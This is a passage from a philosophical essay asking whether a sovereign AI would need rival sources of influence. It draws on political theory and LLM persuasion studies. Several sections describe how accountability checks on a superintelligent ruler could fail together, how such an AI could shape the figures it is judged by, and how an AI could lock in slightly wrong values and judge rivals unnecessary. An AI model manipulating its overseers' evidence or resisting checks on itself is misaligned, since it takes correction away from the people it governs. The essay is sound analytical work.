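Critics accept much of this but think Mercier underestimates deception. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* points out that if people readily believe whatever fits their existing views, a deceiver can exploit those views. Its example is Mercier's own story of giving twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor. Once Mercier believed the man was a doctor, lending him money made sense, and calling him a fraud would have been awkward. Pennycook and Rand, in *The Psychology of Fake News*, report that people who misjudge news often haven't reasoned carefully and rely on shortcuts such as how familiar a claim feels. An authority can make a claim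 familiar by repeating it.

A bigger problem is that an authority may have supplied the beliefs people use to check what it tells them. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. Half a century of free newspapers hadn't undone what they learned as children. Vigilance of Mercier's kind needs beliefs that came from a source other than the authority, even if it doesn't need a rival source when somebody hears a false claim. In the January country, a man who learned at school that the AI's flood maps are always right will find the next map plausible.

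### Empty shops

People can see for themselves when a shop has no meat. By the early 1980s many provincial Soviet cities were rationing meat and butter, and when Siberian coal miners went on strike in July 1989, soap was among their demands. Official reports of rising output probably did little to convince people living with these shortages.

Experience also limits governments in democracies. Zaller reports an analysis by the political scientist Larry Bartels in which income growth in the spring and summer of the election year and the length of time the president's party had held office explain most of the variation in American presidential results. Each term after the first hurt the party as much as a 1.29-point drop in income growth. In 1952 incomes were growing at about 2.4 per cent, but the Democrats had been in office for five terms. Subtracting 1.29 points for each of the four terms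 after the first gives them a score of −2.76, and they lost heavily.

People may also know more than they say. Democrats and Republicans usually give very different answers to some factual questions, such as how well the economy is doing. In two experiments Zaller cites, their answers were much closer when researchers paid them to be accurate.

This limit works without any rival source, as the dissatisfied East Germans around Dresden also suggest. But it covers mainly what people know at first hand, as Schumpeter recognised. A shopper in a queue knows there is a shortage but not whose fault it is, and she may blame central planning or suspect the shop manager of selling the meat on the side. In *The Soviet Citizen* (1959), Alex Inkeles and Raymond Bauer reported on interviews with refugees from the Soviet Union. Most had turned against the regime, yet many still thought the state should own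 heavy industry and provide free health care. They may have been right about health care, but years of shortages had turned them against their rulers without changing much of what those rulers had taught them about economics.

### Many hands

In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why millions of people obey a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands. He argued that the tyrant's other eyes and hands belong to his subjects, so he would fall if they simply stopped serving him. Hume made a narrower point in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). A sultan might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. So even a ruler who governs by fear needs some people's willing support.

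In February 1917, the Russian Tsar lost the support of soldiers in the capital, who joined the crowds. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, recounts that most people had believed the army was loyal to the Tsar and that a revolution was impossible without its help.

Guards can refuse a vile order without reading in a newspaper that it is vile. This limits what a ruler can do with guards who have doubts, but not what he can teach them to believe. A guard who refuses alone may be shot, so he needs to know whether the others would refuse too. La Boétie wrote that however many people still love liberty, they achieve little under a tyrant because they don't know one another.

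### Doubts that nobody mentions

Kuran calls it preference falsification when people publicly support something that they privately oppose. In his model, each person weighs the rewards of taking a side in public against the discomfort of hiding what he or she thinks. Let *S* be the share of public support that people expect the opposition to have. Siding with the government brings a reward *f*(1 − *S*) and siding with the opposition brings *F*(*S*), and each reward grows with the size of that side. Let *N*(1) − *N*(0) be what it costs a complete opponent of the government to pretend to support it. She will keep pretending as long as

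*f*(1 − *S*) − *F*(*S*) > *N*(1) − *N*(0).

As *S* rises, the left side shrinks, and at some point she speaks out. That raises *S* for everyone else.

Suppose ten villagers all dislike the prince. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak once two people have spoken, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Only the first villager speaks, so the prince appears to have 90 per cent support. If the second villager becomes slightly braver and will speak after one person has, the third joins them, then the fourth, and soon all ten have spoken, though hardly anyone's private opinion has changed.

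Kuran's model includes an opposition party from the start. He says the opposition needn't be large or well organised, but there must be "some nucleus of opposition" around which a movement can form. This suggests that private doubt usually needs a rival source before it can restrain a ruler, though a very weak one may be enough.

Sometimes the ruler himself provides the occasion. On 21 December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest and had it televised live. Viewers could hear parts of the crowd begin to jeer before the broadcast cut out. He fled the next day as the army changed sides. But Romania had rival sources of information, and many Romanians had already learned from foreign radio that troops had shot protesters in Timișoara. An honest secret ballot could also reveal hidden doubts, and the January country holds one every year.

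The ballot wouldn't help if people no longer had doubts. Kuran, like the models of persuasion, takes private preferences as given. His theory explains how coerced silence can collapse, but there is no hidden opposition when the AI has made people's approval sincere.

### What rulers don't know, and how long they last

Preference falsification misleads rulers too. According to Kuran, Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest support shortly before it led the revolution against him. Two days before the Russian monarchy fell, the Tsarina wrote that the protesters would probably all stay home if the weather were very cold. The Empress of Iran asked "who is this Khomeini?" in May 1978, eight months before he took her husband's place.

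A ruler who doesn't know who doubts him, or why, can't easily talk them out of it. This is true even if he has no rivals, and silencing critics leaves him knowing even less. But much of a ruler's ignorance comes from his subjects' fear. A ruler who held secret ballots, or whose subjects confided in his advisers, would know much more.

Rulers also die, and their successors may have reasons to contradict them. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later Nikita Khrushchev denounced him before a Communist Party congress. Soviet schools had taught children to revere Stalin until then, and no opposition party or free newspaper forced Khrushchev to denounce him. In a sense, though, the succession had produced a rival, since Khrushchev had competed with Stalin's other lieutenants for power and could blame some of them for Stalin's crimes. Succession doesn't always have this effect, since power in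 North Korea has passed from father to son twice without the new leader repudiating the old one.

### What is left of the premise

The third premise should drop the word "only", because shortages limited what Soviet citizens would believe about their shops, and the Tsar's ignorance limited how well he could answer his subjects' complaints, whether or not anyone was competing with the government to shape their opinions. A more defensible version is that, on matters people can't check for themselves, human rulers' influence on opinion stays within bounds largely because rival sources exist. People who do have doubts also usually need some source outside the ruler's control to stop him in time. "Largely" is a judgement, since nobody has studied a public that had no rival sources at all.

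The two parts call for different kinds of rivals. A rival needs roughly the same strength as the ruler to offset the ruler's account of a distant war, but a few hecklers may be enough to let people know that their neighbours are hungry and angry too.

So the lack of a comparable rival doesn't by itself show that a sovereign AI's influence would be unlimited. Anyone claiming that would also have to show that the other limits would fail. That may be possible, since several of them depend on rulers being mortal, poorly informed and in need of other people to carry out their orders.

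## What changes when one authority is far more capable than everyone else

A sovereign AI wouldn't grow old, might know its subjects far better than any king did, and could give its orders to machines. The main argument's fourth premise is that it would also face no rival of comparable strength. But some of the limits on human rulers might still apply to it. The table assumes an AI like the one in the January country, after a generation in charge.

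| Limit on a human ruler | Under a sovereign AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Divided branches | Weakened | Officials could keep their vetoes and their ambitions, but they might need the AI's help to work out what to veto. |
| Competing elites | Weakened | Politicians could still campaign against the AI's plans, but the AI would know far more about those plans than they did. |
| Free press | Weakened | Newspapers could print what they liked, but many readers would ask the AI whether a story was true. |
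| Exit | Depends on the AI's reach | People could move to a country that the AI didn't govern, if there was one. |
| Stubborn opinion | Weakened over time | Adults who grew up before the AI would keep many of their convictions. Their grandchildren might never acquire them. |
| Experience | Mostly left standing | People would still notice hunger or a flooded street, though they might accept the AI's account of the cause. |
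| Dependence on many hands | Removed | Machines could do the work of soldiers, police and clerks. |
| Ignorance of individual minds | Mostly removed | People would tell their advisers things they told nobody else. |
| Succession | Mostly removed | The AI wouldn't die, and no heir would gain by denouncing it. |

The largest change is probably that the authority would no longer depend on large numbers of people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that dictators with armies of obedient drones would no longer need supporters who could desert them. Carvalho (2025) makes a similar economic argument in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*: elites have always needed other people's labour, and they would have less reason to pay for things like public education if machines did the work. Both works are mainly about people who control powerful AI, but a sovereign AI with its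 own machines would be in the same position, with nobody above it.

It is less clear whether succession would still bring change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could store a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce from that copy. But a sovereign AI would presumably keep learning, and a later version might condemn an earlier one, as Khrushchev condemned Stalin.

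Knowing individual minds may help a persuader less than expected. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that messages an AI tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that personal information made an AI less than half a point more persuasive on a 100-point scale. An authority might gain more from knowing who has begun to have doubts.

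Experience survives best, but a competent AI would keep the shops full, and full shops give nobody a reason to question the syllabus.

### Why the checks might fail together

A country with several weak checks may still be fairly safe if they fail at different times. Rost expects them to fail together under a far more capable authority, and uses central banks to explain why.

Politicians let a central bank set interest rates partly because its economists know more about the subject than they do. They still hold it to account in three ways, which Rost takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The bank publishes its minutes, its governor has to answer a legislature's questions, and politicians can eventually appoint a different governor. If the minutes are evasive, legislators can question the governor, and if the answers are evasive too, they can look at the inflation figures and choose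 somebody else.

All three checks work because legislators, with help from their own economists, can tell roughly how well the bank is doing. With a superintelligent authority, they might not be able to. They might see what had happened but not know whether the AI had caused it, or demand an explanation and not understand it. Replacing the governor has no obvious equivalent when the authority isn't a person, and other penalties would work only if the AI couldn't evade them.

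Suppose each of three checks has an even chance of stopping a serious mistake. If they work independently, one mistake in eight gets past all three. Now suppose the same checks can work only when the overseers can judge the decision for themselves, which they can do for one decision in ten. About 91 per cent of mistakes then get past all three.

Rost thinks other safeguards depend on the same thing. Citizens have to follow an authority's reasons to decide whether they could accept them. They also have to recognise when it is abusing its power to contest what it does. If they can't, they live under what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, subjection to a power that could interfere with them at will. Rost calls the shared condition "cognitive comparability", a rough likeness between the minds of rulers and the people they rule. He believes political theorists have overlooked it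 because it has always held.

People might instead judge the AI by its results, as patients judge a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. Rost thinks this is the most promising route but sees two problems. The AI's actions change the world so much that nobody else can estimate what would have happened without them. It could also foresee which figures people would judge it by and influence those figures. If it announced that its new tax had prevented a recession, legislators would need an independent forecast to dispute this, and might have nobody able to make one.

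Rost anticipates the objection that his test is rigged because it takes standards from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers, and applies them to a ruler that nobody can understand. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while an algorithm that American judges consult in sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that he isn't biased against experts in general. Still, his verdict on superintelligence follows largely from how he defines it, as an authority too far beyond people's judgement for them to check.

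How much of a real AI's conduct people would be unable to judge is a separate question. Checking is often easier than doing, and somebody who could never beat a chess program can still see that it has won. Rost also distinguishes reasoning that is hidden because we lack the tools to inspect it, a problem engineers may be able to fix, from reasoning no human could follow even if it were fully visible.

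He also assumes a single superintelligent authority. He says that several such systems with different aims, checking one another, would change the analysis and may need separate treatment. His argument therefore covers only human overseers and doesn't rule out other kinds of overseer.

### Critics who can't compete

The fourth premise can be true even in a country full of critics. If a sovereign AI left every newspaper open, the country would look much like one with a free and vigorous press. The AI could still have no rival of comparable strength if nothing the papers printed changed many minds.

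Researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI systems are, which gives a rough idea of how far human critics might fall short. In the largest of these experiments, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in 2025, nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive standard model raised agreement with its position by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

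Training and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model size did. A model trained with ten times as much computing power was about 1.6 points more persuasive, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply plenty of information. The methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

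Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbot persuasion with real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Their American experiment had 2,306 participants (SiliconANGLE, 2025). AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political adverts in earlier elections. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland, people moved by about 10 points. But the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

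*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which neither earlier experiment did. The researchers recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI did. After 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI also raised much more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

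The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. So it persuaded people much as a good debater does, but with many more claims. Readers struggled to tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

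If opposed conversations cancelled out, a voter who spent a quarter of an hour with the AI and a quarter of an hour with a coached debater would move only about four points toward the AI's side. Few voters would meet a debater, though. About 1,300 debaters would have to work full time for a year to give ten million adults one 14-minute conversation each. With enough computers, an AI could hold all ten million conversations at once. So human rivals may be weak mainly because they can't talk to enough people, even if they argue nearly as well.

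A rival who can't match the AI's arguments can still attack its credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each held. Some first read a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, and the strongest version made it 28 per cent less persuasive. The share of people who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34 per cent to 22. The warning didn't make people's beliefs more accurate, since ChatGPT was defending the view most economists hold.

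Telling people that an AI means to persuade them does much less. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, found that such a notice didn't detectably weaken the AI's effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61 per cent of people chose a sponsored book after an AI tried to sell it to them, compared with 22 per cent when it only appeared among the options. Disclosing the sponsorship lowered the share only from 61 to 55 per cent. People apparently discount an adviser they take for an opponent more than one they know is trying to persuade them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning drew on Americans' existing party loyalties, and people who had never belonged to a side that distrusted the AI might ignore such a warning.

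### Two AIs on opposite sides

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the rival is another AI. In the study, 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Either a single AI argued for one answer, which was right half the time, or two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers.

People's accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60 per cent with a single adviser, but rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two opposing advisers. The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the person had started out right, since about half of these people ended up with the wrong answer.

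Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar using a stronger model and unfamiliar scientific topics. A debate between two opposed AIs raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single AI did not improve it. When people then answered a different question on the same topic, the gain was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Weaker AI models that judged the same debates got mixed results, and some became less accurate. The weaker models' results matter because people who can't judge a superintelligent AI themselves may hope that a weaker AI can do it for them.

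These trials are the most direct evidence that an equal rival protects people from an AI persuader. The protection was partial, since 30 per cent of the answers in the COVID-19 debates were still wrong. Both studies also deliberately used equally matched debaters, so neither tested a strong AI against a much weaker one, which would be closer to the situation in the fourth premise.

### How far this is from unlimited influence

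Present AI systems are far from being able to make people believe anything. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their 2026 experiments again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

People also have to be willing to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to use in daily life. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

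The open conversation changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion changed it by about 1 point, which could have been chance, though a broader measure showed a very small effect. Four in ten people in the quiet group never came across the argument because no opening for it arose. Those who were likely to hear it more often were no more persuaded. The quiet group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

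These are serious obstacles for a company that wants to influence an election secretly. The AI in the January country wouldn't have to wait for an opportunity, because it writes the lessons and the news. People who found it biased could stop using it only if they had an alternative, so part of the restraint Velez and colleagues found comes from competition.

Even an authority that could produce the 21-point effect in every voter just before a vote could not win a majority for a measure that only 20 per cent would otherwise support, though it could for one with 30 per cent. Velez and colleagues also chose basic income partly because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change.

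The effect of years of persuasion is much harder to estimate. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, which is roughly what the 2025 experiments found for GPT-4o. If the effects of repeated conversations simply added up, monthly ones would eventually move that person by up to 17 points, and weekly ones by nearly 50. They probably wouldn't simply add up, since people run out of new arguments to hear. But no experiment has followed people for years, and the participants in these experiments all grew up hearing many sides. We therefore can't use the results to set an upper limit on how much a sovereign AI could influence children it had taught from the age of five.

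### Whether one AI will pull ahead

The fourth premise describes a possible future, because at the end of 2026 every AI has rivals. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied on its index, which combines many tests of ability. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well four developers' models changed people's political opinions. Anthropic's models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 was the least, but all four companies sell models that can argue with voters.

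That future could come about because a small lead grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a simple example in which economies grow faster and faster, with a size at time *t* of

*E*(*t*) = *e*<sup>*t*²</sup>.

If one economy is a single unit of time ahead of another, the ratio between them is

*e*<sup>(*t*+1)²</sup> / *e*<sup>*t*²</sup> = *e*<sup>2*t*+1</sup>,

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and about 150 when *t* is 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the same head start would keep the ratio constant. The leader could also use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce materials and sites for power stations, or to influence regulations in its own favour.

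An agreement could also leave a sovereign AI without rivals. The same work suggests that the major powers might accept a world government to avoid a dangerous race, and that its constitution could last a very long time because no other state would compete with it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give reasons to doubt that one country would pull so far ahead. They argue that the first state to build a superintelligent AI would gain a decisive military advantage only if the AI's abilities improved very suddenly. If progress were gradual, other states could build their own and keep up. They could also anticipate the danger and interfere, for instance by attacking data centres. And the leader would have to overcome its opponents' nuclear weapons. Carvalho similarly thinks that how far AI concentrates economic power depends on how easily latecomers can catch up with the best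 models.

The disagreement is mostly about speed. In the growth example, both economies follow the same curve and no knowledge passes between them. Real developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, which should narrow a lead that takes years to build. A lead that became decisive within a few weeks would leave little time for copying or sabotage.

Several equally capable AIs still might not give the public competing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that supply persuasive AI could decide which positions it will argue for. If the leading companies all refused to let their models defend some position, people who held it would have no leading AI to argue for it, even if the companies competed hard for customers.

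Rivalry between countries has a similar weakness. Katzke and Futerman expect that an AI powerful enough to dominate other states would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home. Two sovereign AIs could then check each other abroad while each taught its own population, much as German princes once chose their subjects' religion. For people in either country, the fourth premise would be true in practice unless they could hear from the other AI.

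## Whether a well-meaning sovereign would need rivals

Madison wrote in *The Federalist 51* that if angels governed people, "neither external nor internal controls on government would be necessary". The builders of a sovereign AI would be trying to make something close to an angel. If they succeeded, it might not matter that nobody could compete with it to influence people's opinions.

### The case for doing without rivals

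Human rulers need watching because they are selfish and ignorant. A prince might build a dam partly to please a cousin who sells cement, and never learn what the people in the valley think because they are afraid to tell him. A superintelligent AI with the right values would have neither fault. *Why we need friendly AI* argues that giving a machine humane values would be hard but may be possible, and that such a machine could do enormous good.

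This AI would also have no motive to manufacture consent. The prince wants to be popular so that he can stay in power, whereas an AI that cared only about people's good would want to know if it had made a mistake. If its teaching had changed people's minds, it could estimate by how much and discount that part of their approval. Suppose 70 per cent of the country approves of a plan, and the AI calculates that its own lessons account for 25 of those percentage points. It would count only the other 45 and drop the plan for lack of a majority. If it followed extrapolated volition, it would be guided by what people would think if they were better informed, so it could ignore a misled majority altogether.

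Having rivals also has drawbacks. AIs competing for the public would have an incentive to use the most persuasive methods, which Hackenburg and colleagues found tend to make a model less accurate. Superintelligent powers might also fight worse wars than Europe's rival states did. And if an AI's values are exactly right, any rival that disagrees with them is wrong, so giving that rival an equal hearing would only help it mislead people.

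### Dahl's guardians

Plato wanted wise, public-spirited experts, whom he called Guardians, to rule. Dahl considered guardianship the main rival to democracy, and *Democracy and its critics* (Dahl, 1989) gives one chapter to the idea and the next to criticising it. In an essay on the subject, Dahl says Guardians would need to know what is good, know how to achieve it, and have the virtue to pursue it.

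In *On Democracy*, Dahl doubts that anybody meets this standard. He argues that governing requires ethical judgements and trade-offs that science cannot settle, such as whether to save a wilderness if miners would lose their jobs. He also argues that power corrupts, so even wise guardians would probably become despots within a few generations. Both objections fail if we grant that the AI has moral knowledge and lasting virtue. His conclusion that nobody is qualified to hold "complete and final authority" is weaker against an AI, because he was comparing adults with each other. The philosopher David Estlund observes that a large enough gap in competence can justify overruling children, and asks whether a similar gap could justify rule by those who know better. The gap between a superintelligence and us might be larger than the gap between us and a six-year-old.

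Some of Dahl's points still hold. Superior knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to command. A physician may know far more than you about your illness, but you still decide whether to have the operation. This is a reason to leave people the final say, which they could have even if the AI had no rival. But they would need opinions of their own to use that say well, and voters in the January country get most of their opinions from the AI.

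Dahl also asked who would choose the first guardians, how they would obtain people's consent, and how anyone would dismiss them if they turned out badly. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, rejects Dahl's case for democracy, but lists among the arguments for it that only the people can say who counts as an elite. Even if an AI could have the knowledge and virtue that guardians need, somebody would have to work out whether a particular AI had them, and a badly designed AI might sincerely believe that it did.

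Rost argues that judging a sovereign AI by its results leads to a regress, because the AI might be the only one able to tell whether the measures of its success captured what people care about. A rival with similar abilities could check those measures. Such a rival would be useful even to people governed by a perfectly good AI, since they would otherwise have little evidence that it was good.

### Perpetual childhood

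In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill considered the old saying that a good despot would be the best ruler. He thought the work would require such extraordinary abilities that hardly anyone would agree to do it. But he set aside this difficulty, which a superintelligence might not face, and asked what sort of country would result. It would have "one man of superhuman mental activity" in charge of "a mentally passive people". Mill believed that the passivity followed from absolute power itself, because few people will think hard about a question when their answer can't affect anything.

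According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill argued that democracy makes rulers consider everyone's interests, leads to better-informed decisions, and improves citizens' characters. A well-meaning superintelligence would consider people's interests without being forced to, and it might already be better informed than they are, so the argument about character is the hardest for it to answer.

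Later in the same book, Mill claimed that no community had kept progressing for long without a conflict between its strongest power and some rival, such as a king and his people. When one side won completely and no new conflict followed, he argued, the community stagnated and then decayed. Mill was generalising from history, and a superintelligence could presumably keep inventing things without opposition. His claim may hold better for people's own abilities.

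Tocqueville described a similar danger in *Democracy in America* in 1840. He expected the rulers of democratic nations to become guardians rather than tyrants. He imagined an "immense and tutelary power" that provides for people's needs, manages their affairs and keeps them in "perpetual childhood". A parent also has authority over a child, he noted, but uses it to prepare the child for adulthood. This is a good reply to those who compare people under an AI to children, because parents expect their children to become as competent as they are.

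Tocqueville preferred an elected guardian to an unaccountable one, but he didn't think elections would cure people's dependence. They would leave it "just long enough to select their master" and then return to it. He thought subjection in small matters was especially harmful because people experience it every day. In the January country, a woman might let her adviser choose her dentist, write to her sister and settle a quarrel about a hedge. When January comes, she has to judge the AI's policy on the coast after a year of making hardly any decisions herself.

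Nobody has shown that people decline in this way. Dahl believed that democracy develops people's characters better than any alternative, but called this claim "highly plausible but unproved" because the effect is so hard to measure. Citizens of modern welfare states don't seem especially docile, though they have most of the remedies Tocqueville recommended: a free press, independent courts, local self-government and private associations.

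A sovereign AI that took this danger seriously could let towns run their own schools and roads and make their own mistakes. People who argue over a bridge get practice in weighing evidence, even if nobody opposes the AI. They would get less practice in judging the AI itself, and a rival would help with that.

### The kind master

Pettit objects to a benevolent sovereign even if its subjects flourish. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) uses the Roman example of a slave with a kindly master. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master allows it. In Pettit's view, people are free only if nobody has this kind of standby control over them.

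He also considers a prisoner who wants to escape. If being free just meant getting what you want, the prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. By the same reasoning, a sovereign AI could make everyone free by teaching them to want whatever it had decided to do.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence and concludes that even a friendly one would make us its pets. It might ask us what we wanted and then do it, but we would have no way to stop it if it no longer asked. Sparrow thinks we would be free only if the AI were designed so that it could never want to act against our interests. He doubts that anyone could build such an AI, and he warns that making its motives permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent.

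Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that this argument proves too much. God could also interfere in our lives at will, and we couldn't overthrow him, so anyone who accepts Sparrow's reasoning should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck also argues that an AI could be a genuine agent even if it were incapable of some desires, just as a decent person is an agent despite being unable to want to torture a child for fun.

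The God that Luck discusses is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good. But the comparison separates two objections to a benevolent sovereign, one about danger and one about status. If the sovereign were certain to be good, people would have nothing to fear from it, and Pettit could object only to their lower status. Many parents would accept a lower status in exchange for a cure for their child's illness, and it isn't obvious that they would be wrong.

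If Pettit is right, even a well-meaning sovereign needs rivals. He argues that citizens need independent media, courts, statistical offices and the freedom to organise to contest what a government does. People who lose a political decision should be able to regard it as tough luck rather than the work of a will indifferent to them. The families on the January country's coast lost a vote after the AI had spent two years persuading their neighbours. They would have had more reason to call it tough luck if somebody of similar ability had argued their side.

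But a rival is not enough for this kind of freedom. A slave whose master fears a neighbour may get better treatment and still be a slave. If two sovereign AIs restrained each other but people could control neither, people would be in much the same position.

### A small mistake

So far the AI's values have been right. Suppose instead that they are slightly wrong, and that neither the AI nor anyone else knows it. The values concern how much weight, from 0 to 100, a government should give to keeping people safe rather than letting them take risks with their own lives. People who thought it over by themselves would settle on 50, but the builders have given the AI 60.

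The AI defers to human reflection. Each year its teaching moves the public's average view halfway towards its own, simply because it explains its view well. The AI then asks people what they think and moves its own view a fifth of the way towards theirs.

| Year | Public's view | AI's view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| 1 | 55 | 59 | 4 |
| 2 | 57 | 58.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |
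| Long run | 58.3 | 58.3 | 0 |

More than four-fifths of the mistake is permanent, and after a few years there is almost no disagreement left to reveal it. If the AI had listened without teaching, its view would have fallen to 58, then 56.4, and eventually to 50. Even an AI that adopted the public's view outright every year would stop at 55, because it would have moved people there before asking them.

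The AI would also become more confident. Suppose it starts out thinking that its values are as likely to be wrong as right, and assumes that in any year the public is twice as likely to move towards its view if that view is right as if it is wrong. If the public then moves towards its view five years in a row, the AI will put the odds at 32 to 1 that its values are right, although the public would have moved that way in either case.

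*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a similar loop exists between today's language models and their users, and could lead people to converge on false beliefs. It supports this with a mathematical model and simulations. In real chatbot conversations, it also finds that the variety of ideas in people's messages dropped suddenly after new versions of GPT came out, and stayed lower. This is weak evidence for the most worrying part of the hypothesis, the convergence on false beliefs, since people's ideas can become less varied without becoming false.

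A rival can break the loop if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a second AI starts at 40, is as persuasive as the first and listens as much, and the public moves halfway towards the average of the two. The public will stay at 50, and both AIs will gradually move to 50. A second AI that also started at 60 would change nothing. One that started at 40 and never listened would slowly bring everyone down to 40, including the first AI. So the fear that a rival would spread its own errors is reasonable, but it applies to stubborn rivals in particular.

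### Removing the influence

The AI might be able to correct for its own teaching if it does so early. If it knows that it moved people halfway towards 60 in the first year, it can work back from 55 to 50. But if it taught at the same rate for ten years, holding its own view at 60, before it tried the calculation, the public's view would be about 59.99. To recover the original 50, the AI would have to multiply the remaining gap by 1,024, so a survey error of a hundredth of a point would put its answer out by about ten points.

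A well-meaning sovereign would do better to record what people thought before it began to teach, and extrapolate from that, so that its later influence couldn't contaminate the record. But people also change for good reasons, and an AI that relied on their old preferences might hold them back. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the preferences he started with. If he endorsed unhealthy thoughts at the start, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

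Using people's current preferences has the opposite problem. Another of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his AI shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates every later one +100. After three, his total is +100, compared with zero if the AI had left him alone. An AI that maximised the total of the ratings he gave at the time would therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways for an AI to deal with changing preferences. Each either encouraged influence that people wouldn't want or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing.

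Extrapolation is meant to avoid both problems by relying on neither the old preferences nor the current ones. That is probably the best reply, and it may well give the right answer about Bob. But the AI still has to decide which changes in a person are improvements. Carroll and colleagues point out that an example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can look like manipulation or help, depending on the story told with it. If Bob were a smoker who didn't want to read about cancer and was later glad he had, most of us would approve.

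An AI with slightly wrong values would make such decisions slightly wrongly. The one that starts at 60 might regard growing caution as a sign of wisdom, and so predict that people at their wisest would agree with it. No actual person would have a chance to object, unless the builders had included something like Yudkowsky's Last Judge. The problem is harder with people born after the AI took over, because there would be no record of what they thought before it taught them. The AI would have to imagine how they would have grown up without it, and choose among many possible upbringings.

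### Useful or required

*The Veto Variable* (2026) asks, but doesn't settle, whether people's control over an AI is good in itself or only as insurance for their welfare. If it is only insurance, rivals may not be worth having. Suppose they always reduce welfare by 2 points, through quarrels and delay, but prevent a loss of 30 points if the AI's values turn out to be wrong. They are then worth having if the chance of wrong values is more than about 7 per cent. Pettit wouldn't accept this calculation, because he objects to living under a master even when that life is safe.

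The calculation also depends on who estimates the chance of error. After five years of growing agreement, the AI that started at 60 put its chance of being wrong at only 3 per cent. It could conclude in good faith that allowing a rival would do more harm than good, but it would do so because of the same process that had hidden its mistake.

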